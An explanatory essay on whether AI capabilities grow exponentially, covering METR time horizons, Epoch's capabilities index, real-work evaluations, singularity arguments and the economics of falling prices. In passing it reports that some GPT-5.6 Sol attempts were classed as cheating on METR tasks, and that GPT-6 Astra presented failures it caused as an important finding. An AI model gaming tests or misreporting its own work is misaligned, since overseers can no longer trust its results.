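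Some tasks have a quality threshold below which the result is of little use. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye of the research group Epoch AI tested AI models on their colleagues' ordinary work. They had to drop a basic chart-making task from the tests because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step. With a slightly worse model, someone would have had to check and fix every chart, so a small gain in quality removed most of the labour. Past the threshold, further improvement adds little, as with extra pixels in a camera.

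Algorithmic progress partly addresses the complaint about cost. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, a step that takes 70 times the computing power today will take no more than the previous step did in about four years. A developer willing to wait can avoid the larger bill, but companies that want to stay ahead of their competitors have to pay it.

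### Altman's three claims

In February 2025, a month after Ord's essay appeared, Altman published *Three Observations* about the economics of AI:

- The intelligence of a model is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months.
- The social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature".

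Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources is close to what Ord says of the o1 charts. Altman presents it as good news, because it means that spending more brings predictable gains. He cites the scaling laws as evidence and says they are accurate over many orders of magnitude. But those laws describe errors in predicting text, and they are power laws, not logarithmic ones. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so whether it grows logarithmically depends partly on how one measures it.

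To support his claim about cost, Altman writes that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. By OpenAI's list prices, that figure fits the smaller GPT-4o mini much better than GPT-4o. The claim still holds for GPT-4o mini, because Epoch AI's index of test results rates it about the same as the original GPT-4 (127 and 126). A 150-fold drop in about sixteen months is even faster than tenfold a year, which would halve the price about every three and a half months. Other estimates are lower, such as the 3.2-fold a year that Tadepalli reports for open models at a fixed score on science questions. The price per token can also overstate the savings, since a reasoning model may use many more tokens for the same question.

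The claim about value comes with no evidence at all. Altman simply states it, and concludes that exponentially increasing investment has no reason to stop in the near future. The whole argument depends on it, as a little algebra shows. Let intelligence be $I = k\log R$, where $R$ is resources. If value is proportional to $I$, exponential growth in resources produces only linear growth in value. If value is exponential in intelligence, so that $V = e^{cI}$, then

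$$V = e^{ck\log R} = R^{ck},$$

which is a power law, and value grows exponentially over time. Super-exponential value would mean more than this. Each tenfold increase in resources would have to multiply value by a larger factor than the last one did, for example doubling it, then tripling it, then quadrupling it.

This could be tested by measuring what people gain from models at three or more levels of intelligence, since two levels give only one factor. Ord also suggests that financial returns may rise very quickly with the technical measures. If returns did rise faster than spending, he adds, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. But their spending reflects what investors expect, which can be wrong, and doesn't directly measure what users gain.

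### METR's time horizon

Ord wrote in January 2025 that most measures of AI capabilities didn't show exponential progress over time. Two months later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a measure that does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure rates a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score automatically. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of their successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates. An AI model then attempts each task six times. The model usually does better on short tasks than on long ones, and METR fits an S-shaped curve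 to its chance of success, which one can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $k$ sets how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50 percent time horizon. METR also reports the horizon for 80 percent success, which is shorter but has grown at a similar rate.

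OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

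In January 2026 METR moved to a larger collection of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. Using these tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, when its record begins, and every 130.8 days since 2023. The faster rate multiplies the horizon by about seven each year, compared with 1.4 for Moore's law.

METR tried several curves on the results of models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, though growth could still level off later.

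The horizon has grown much faster than one would expect from the scaling law for loss. In a simple model where a program can't correct its mistakes, it must halve its error rate per step to complete tasks twice as long. To match the horizon's growth since 2023, error rates would have to halve about every four months, compared with five and a half years for the loss. Real models do correct some of their mistakes, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is so large that the 2020 formula is of little use for predicting how well today's models handle long tasks.

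Recent models are hard to measure this way. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't give reliable horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored attempts it classed as cheating. Counting those attempts as failures gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The lower figure is roughly on trend, with a doubling about every 140 days since GPT-5. The higher figure is 24 times as large, a gap that would normally take about twenty months of progress to close.

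METR also warns against treating the horizon as a measure of jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and the people it times are new to them, like freelancers on their first day. Someone who knows the project would often be much faster. AI models do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when a person judges the whole piece of work than when a program checks it. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

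*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

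### The same progress on other scales

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such indexes use a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes for mathematics tests, the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the question's difficulty $b_j$:

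$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j).$$

The number $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model earns a high ability score by correctly answering questions that most other models get wrong, so the scale can extend upwards as long as people keep adding harder questions.

As with chess ratings, a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, and the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a 10 percent higher score doesn't mean a model is 10 percent more capable.

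On this index, the best score has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, o1 scored 143 in December 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. A straight line is roughly what we would expect from Altman's logarithm if resources grew exponentially, but a single logarithmic law doesn't explain why the line suddenly became steeper.

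METR's exponential and Epoch's straight line are largely the same trend on different scales. To compare them, Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon and fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted the curves to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the following six months. Two straight lines best described both measures and the mathematics index, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

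The size of the acceleration depends on the method. When Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend at a particular date, it found that the index's growth sped up by 90 percent in April 2024 and that of METR's horizon by 40 percent that October. A fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which would make a break hard to detect. Epoch notes that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

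A single index also hides differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Ordinary test scores cannot exceed 100 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100 percent on the hacking test ExploitBench. The next model can gain at most two points on that level of FrontierMath and none on ExploitBench, however much better it is.

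| Measure | Recent figure | Shape over time on an ordinary axis |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, in hours | Doubles every 131 days | Exponential |
| The same horizon, counted in doublings | 2.8 doublings a year | Straight line |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises by 14 points a year | Straight line, steeper since 2024 |
| FrontierMath, hardest level | 98% | Almost flat from now on |

Of these measures, only the horizon is in units that most people use outside AI research. It is the length of the longest task a model can complete in about half of its attempts. An hour of a programmer's work has a price, but nobody buys work according to the longest task a worker can complete half the time. A company with thousands of ten-minute jobs may gain nothing when the horizon rises from eight hours to sixteen.

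### How models do on real work

Hong and colleagues tested AI models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by hand, using the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

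A result that meets 65 percent of the criteria still fails the task, and Epoch would have rejected every such result or sent it back for revision. The unmet criteria also tend to be the difficult ones. When Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but drew a chart too crowded to read easily.

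In the next round, three weeks later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, even though they roughly tie on Epoch's own benchmark index. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

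Between the two rounds, the best average rose by 17 points, but the number of tasks that met the standard stayed at zero. That is partly because Epoch had already removed the chart-making task that a model could do. But the result also shows how AI can improve quickly while an employer sees little change, since someone still has to find and fix the mistakes in every piece of work.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it, with no partial credit. At the test's release, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, about double the 8.3 percent of Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the increase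 came from better supporting software. The success rate has risen about sixfold since the test's release, and another sixfold rise would bring it to nearly 100 percent, so any exponential growth in this measure can continue only for about as many doublings as it has already had.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results and Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

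A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a little under two years at METR's recent rate. If AI performance on real work stayed behind the benchmarks by that factor, it would still improve exponentially. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons. However, four months is a short period, and the extrapolated horizons are well above 16 hours, the longest that METR considered reliable with its earlier tasks. His comparison is evidence against extrapolating the benchmarks to ordinary work, but it is weaker evidence for any particular growth rate.

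Another approach is to measure how much time a better model saves its user. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The two models are 7.5 points apart on Epoch's index. The pilot covered only one task, and it was the kind AI models do best, because a program's running time is easy to measure automatically.

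## Whether intelligence can be extrapolated from hardware growth

The simplest argument from Moore's law to machine intelligence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The power of computer hardware grows exponentially.
2. The intelligence of machines rises in proportion to the power of their hardware.
3. So the intelligence of machines grows exponentially.

If hardware power grows exponentially and intelligence rises in proportion to it, intelligence also grows exponentially. Hardware power has grown roughly exponentially for decades, though ordinary processors have followed the trend less well since 2004. The claim that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware power needs separate evidence. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, the same hardware growth would produce only linear growth in intelligence.

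The best-known philosophical arguments for rapid growth, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, add a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design better machines. Both arguments still depend on one quantity rising in proportion to another, and Bostrom uses Moore's law as part of his evidence.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would start an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned this into an argument with explicit premises. The crucial premise, the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

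Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. By the thesis, that machine can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After $n$ generations, intelligence is $1.1^n$ times the human level, and it passes 100 times that level in the 49th generation. But if each percentage increase is half the one before (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent), intelligence never gets more than about 21 percent above the human level.

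In Chalmers's hypothetical "speed explosion", processor speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. If this pattern continued, speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but thinks machines could still become far faster than people. The calculation assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work, but Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had to rise eighteen-fold to keep chips doubling.

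Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle to human-level AI, and wrote that "hardware extrapolation is not a good guide". To support the proportionality thesis, he compared people. He wrote that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design "nothing of importance".

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections to the Turing example. First, it is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Second, intelligence is different from design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right. A thesis about every future generation of machines needs more support than one case from the 1930s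 and 1940s.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected more formally that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. In a later reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that his definitions require every step to have at least a fixed size. This resolves the formal problem, but steps of that size may not always be available.

Chalmers also admits that his argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. He finds this link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

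### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives a formula for the growth of a system's intelligence $I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

$O$ is optimization power, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. $R$ is recalcitrance, the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If the system does its own research with effort proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance is constant, its intelligence grows exponentially.

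To get something faster, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls. He imagines a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in a constant effort $c$, which he describes as roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Under constant effort, a fixed percentage gain means ever larger absolute gains, so each unit of intelligence must get easier to add. In suitable units, $R = 1/I$. Once the system contributes its own effort as well,

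$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c + I}{1/I} = I\,(c + I).$$

The system's intelligence doubles 7.5 months after it begins contributing as much as the people do, and becomes infinite after 18 months. This is hyperbolic growth, which is faster than any exponential.

Thorstad replies that Bostrom misreads the history, because hardware capacity, not intelligence, doubled, and research effort did not stay constant. If intelligence rose by the same amount each year between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose eighteen-fold, then each unit of improvement took eighteen times as much effort at the end as at the start, so recalcitrance was rising.

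Whether recalcitrance falls also depends on the unit of intelligence. If we count in doublings, Bostrom's imagined system gains one unit every 18 months from constant effort, so its recalcitrance doesn't change. We can't say whether intelligence is getting easier or harder to increase until someone defines a unit for it.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he expects growth to slow as discoveries get harder and as it runs into bottlenecks and physical limits. His remaining objection is about hardware.

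The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, or about 33 million-fold. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Few people would say that they have. Thorstad argues that anyone who does must explain what they mean by "intelligence", and why this kind of intelligence should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI or give machines the enormous powers that people expect of superintelligence.

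He also concludes from a study of five tasks by Thompson and colleagues that exponential growth in computing capacity has led "at best to linear growth in performance" on almost any measure. He asks his opponents to name a measure that consistently grows exponentially, and says nobody has yet offered a plausible one.

The transistor figures are a good argument against intelligence growing in strict proportion to computing capacity. Thorstad goes further, writing that if intelligence rises less than proportionally with capacity, it can grow exponentially only if capacity grows faster than exponentially. This is true if returns are logarithmic but not if they follow a power law. Transistor counts doubled about 25 times in those fifty years. If intelligence rose with the tenth root of the count, it doubled about two and a half times, reaching about 5.6 times its starting level. That increase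 is not absurd, and the growth is still exponential, with a doubling every 20 years.

Exponential growth that takes two centuries to produce a thousandfold increase is too slow to support the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad gives the example of 2 percent annual growth, which would take almost 350 years. His objection is therefore stronger against a hardware-driven intelligence explosion than against exponential growth in general.

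### Candidates for an exponential measure

A linear rise in Elo chess ratings, one of Thorstad's examples, corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of winning. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten defined a second rating, "ExpElo", which makes exactly the same predictions as Elo but grows exponentially when Elo grows linearly. He still preferred Elo, because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

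That custom shows that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, but not that each class is an equal step in intelligence. One of Felten's readers, Sami Liedes, objected that we only have an ordering of players from worse to better, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably correct for chess, but thought other tasks had a natural measure, such as the share of images a program mislabels. He also pointed out that perfect play sets a ceiling, which one researcher's work put at a rating of about 3600, and neither version of the rating can grow past it.

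METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a better candidate. It appeared after Thorstad's article. The horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year. Ord cites an estimate that the computing power used in training doubled twice a year, or about 3.6 times including the savings from better algorithms. The comparison is rough because these figures cover different periods, but the relation between the horizon and computing power looks much closer to proportional than to logarithmic.

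Even so, this would be a poor basis for extrapolating from chips. Most of the growth in computing power used for training came from bigger budgets, because chips improve much more slowly than that computing power grew. A forecast that assumed the horizon would rise in proportion to transistor counts would have been for a doubling every two years.

Elo and the time horizon probably do not measure intelligence. A program can beat every human at chess and be unable to do anything else. The time horizon covers more tasks, but only technical ones that a computer can score. A model can also lengthen its time horizon just by making fewer careless mistakes, and we wouldn't say that a person who makes half as many careless mistakes as before has become twice as intelligent.

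As an alternative, Thorstad suggests measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, an idea from the AI researcher François Chollet. Elo and the horizon don't measure this because they don't account for how much training the system needed. Scores on ARC, Chollet's series of puzzle tests, can't show an exponential trend for much longer, since GPT-6 Astra's score on one version is already close to the maximum.

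The time horizon shows that performance can grow faster than linearly, so it is the kind of exponential performance measure Thorstad asked for. But he also required that growth in the measure come with a proportional increase in the ability to design AI, and the time horizon hasn't met that condition. When METR asked recent models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful, even though the models had time horizons of many hours.

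### How research can accelerate while discoveries get harder

A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that diminishing returns don't guarantee a slowdown in self-improvement, because the research output of AI systems can grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. On this view, the argument doesn't require a measure of intelligence, only that the cost of research work fall fast enough.

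Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI system does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows.

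If each doubling instead requires only 50 percent more papers than the last, the second doubling requires 3 papers, which two copies write in a month and a half. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so all of them together take eight months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but in this one the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

We can write this as a general model. Let $S$ be the quality of the software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, and let $C$ be all the research effort so far. Then

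$$S = a\,C^{r}, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = b\,S,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The parameter $r$ is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. One doubling of $S$ requires $C$ to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last. Research meanwhile goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

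times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| $r$ | Effort per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

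Growth is exponential if $r = 1$ and hyperbolic if $r$ is greater than 1. If $r$ is less than 1, growth slows down but can still be fast for a while. For example, with an $r$ of 0.7, software improves 32-fold in the first ten months.

In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that design performance rose only with the logarithm of intelligence. The growth rate $dI/dt$ would then be proportional to $\log I$, and intelligence would grow roughly like $t \log t$, only slightly faster than linearly. His feedback loop differs from Forethought's only in how output depends on input. Logarithmic returns rule out an explosion, while power-law returns allow one if $r$ is above 1.

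Thorstad, replying to comments on the digest, said that acceleration matters only if it is sustained. World population grew at an accelerating rate for a long time, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. His critic answered that duration doesn't matter if machines overtake people along the way. The model can't settle this disagreement because it describes how much research the machines do but doesn't include a human level to compare them with.

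### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate $r$ from human research, before that research is automated, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown. Forethought collects several such estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
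| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing the median improvement of 28 percent a year that Sherry and Thompson's survey found for problems with a billion items by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Most programmers and graduates don't invent algorithms, so their numbers may be a poor measure of the effort behind these improvements.

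Forethought then adjusts the estimates, which leave out techniques applied after training, such as better prompting, and largely miss new abilities. Correcting each omission might as much as double $r$, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. However, all the historical progress took place while computing power was also growing, and researchers used that power for their experiments, so Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

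That range covers both outcomes, and which is more likely depends on the adjustments. Halving the image-recognition figure to allow for fixed hardware, without making the upward adjustments, gives 0.7, which means progress slows. Forethought considers an explosion "at least decently likely" but says nobody can be confident either way.

Its main obstacle is the need for computing power to run experiments. With better software, each experiment needs less computing power, and researchers can often predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Forethought says past inventions may have worked only because hardware kept growing, and leaves this for others to investigate.

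The later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this happened to a considerable extent. Measured in doublings per year, the efficiency of small models improved about a third as fast as that of large ones. If fixed hardware slowed progress by the same proportion, an $r$ of 2 would drop to about 0.7.

In Tadepalli's figures for language models, $r$ is also close to the threshold. He estimates that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew 2.4-fold, which implies an $r$ of about 1 if staff numbers stand in for cumulative effort. His range for efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, gives an $r$ between 0.5 and 2.3.

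A second obstacle is that training each new system can take several months. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain cuts training time to a third and leaves a tenfold gain for building a stronger system. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion more than prevent one. Physical limits would eventually bring $r$ down to zero, but nobody knows how far away they are.

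Chips had a much higher $r$. Forethought cites an estimate of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics processors since 2006. The eighteen-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad uses as evidence of a slowdown is therefore compatible with acceleration, if automated researchers could do all the work. But they would still have to wait for factories, materials and electricity, and Thorstad points out that a single process that is hard to speed up can delay the whole loop.

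### The forecasts of Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automating AI research will then compress so much progress into a single year that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

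Patel bases this forecast on AI's recent progress in fields where answers are easy to verify, such as mathematics, and on what that progress implies for AI research. He also argues that AI already speeds up research considerably at the leading companies, citing an assessment METR made after three months inside Anthropic. His forecast doesn't require an $r$ above 1, since a very fast start can produce a lot of progress even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

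The comparison with mathematics fits AI research better when results are easy to check, as in METR's pilot experiment, where the test was whether a new method made a training program run faster. It is harder to check whether a research question was worth asking, and METR found models weaker where the work needs judgment.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses an objection from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this. Patel replies that he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and that this makes them less productive. He thinks it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work.

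Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50 percent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Still, he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

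Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a transcript of an earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues for a slower transition by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution. That revolution involved much more than additional horsepower: farming, transport, law and finance all changed at around the same time, and people moved to cities. Very smart AI systems would likewise be only one of many changes that the economy needs. The argument concerns bottlenecks outside the laboratory, so someone could accept it and still expect AI research itself to accelerate. Judging by the interview's title, Erdil's forecast has shortened from about 30 years to 14, although "AGI" and "full automation" may not mean exactly the same thing.

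## What consumers gain when a technology gets cheaper

Faster chips and more capable AI models make many things cheaper to do, but how much people gain depends on how much more of those things they want. The longest price record is for artificial light. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) found that, after inflation, light in Britain cost more than 3,000 times as much in 1800 as in 2000. At the pace of Moore's law, the price would have fallen that far in about 23 years. The benefit to consumers grew far more slowly than the price fell, and by 2000 a further price drop was worth very little.

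### Consumer surplus as an area

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they do pay, added up over every unit they buy. Suppose a household would pay up to £6 for its first hour of lamplight in an evening, £4 for the second and £2 for the third. At £3 an hour it buys two hours, and its surplus is £3 on the first plus £1 on the second, or £4. If the price drops to £1, it buys all three hours and its surplus rises to £9. Of the extra £5, £4 is a saving on the two hours it was already buying, and £1 is the surplus on the third hour.

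Economists draw this as a demand curve, with price on the vertical axis and the quantity people buy on the horizontal axis. Consumer surplus is the area under the curve and above the price. When the price falls, this area gains a strip along the bottom, which is wider if people buy a lot more at the lower price.

How strongly buyers respond is called the price elasticity of demand, $e$. If $e$ is 0.5, a price cut of 1 percent makes people buy about half a percent more. With a constant elasticity, the demand curve is

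$$q = A\,p^{-e},$$

where $p$ is the price and $q$ the quantity. If the price starts at 1, $A$ is both the quantity people buy at the start and the amount they spend. The gain as the price falls from 1 to $p$ is the area of the strip:

$$\text{gain} = \int_p^1 A\,u^{-e}\,du = \frac{A\,(1 - p^{\,1-e})}{1-e},$$

or $A \ln(1/p)$ when $e = 1$.

### What an exponentially falling price is worth

In this example, a product's price halves every two years for twenty years, falling to 1/1,024 of its starting price. A household spends 100 a year on it at first. The table shows how much better off the household is each year than it would have been at the original price.

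| Elasticity | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 10 | Gain in year 20 | Spending in year 20 | Shape of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | 165 | 194 | 3 | Levels off below 200 |
| 1 | 69 | 347 | 693 | 100 | Straight line |
| 1.5 | 83 | 931 | 6,200 | 3,200 | Exponential in the long run |

The price falls at the same rate in all three rows. With an elasticity of 0.5, the household uses 32 times as much of the product by the end, but its bill has shrunk to 3, so even a price of zero could save it very little more. With an elasticity of 1, the bill stays at 100 and every halving of the price is worth another 69. With an elasticity of 1.5, the bill keeps growing, so each halving saves more than the last. In the long run, the gain doubles every four years, while the price halves every two.

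The formula holds income fixed, which matters most in the last row. If a household earns 10,000 a year, spending that starts at 100 and doubles every four years would take up its whole income after about 27 years. So an elasticity above 1 can't last indefinitely on a fixed income.

It also doesn't account for the money a cheaper product frees up for everything else. When a price falls by 1 percent, a household that spends a share $s$ of its income on the product can buy everything it bought before for $s$ percent less. If the share stays constant (an elasticity of 1), a price fall by a factor of $F$ is worth as much as multiplying income by $F^s$. With this effect included, the 1,024-fold price fall is worth about 7 percent more income to a household with a share of 1 percent, almost the same as the 693 in the table. Strictly speaking, this gain is exponential and not linear, but it would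 take 200 years to double the household's effective income. Only someone who spent their entire income on the product would see their living standard rise as fast as the price fell.

The other big assumption is that nobody finds new uses. A new use shifts the whole demand curve outward, which makes $A$ larger and raises the gain in proportion. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, give the example of cars, which weren't worth much to buyers until there were roads, petrol stations and suburbs with supermarkets. The surplus from cars could therefore grow even in years when they got no cheaper. Rising incomes usually shift the curve outward too. If $A$ grows by 2 percent a year, so does the ceiling on the gain in the first row. The benefit then grows exponentially, but at a pace set by incomes or new uses rather than by the price.

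### Nordhaus's price of light

Applying this over a long period requires the price of what people actually want. A fuel price index can track candles, gas and electricity, but people buy all three for light. The Yale economist William Nordhaus therefore calculated the price of light itself by dividing the price of a unit of energy by the amount of light each kind of lamp produces from it.

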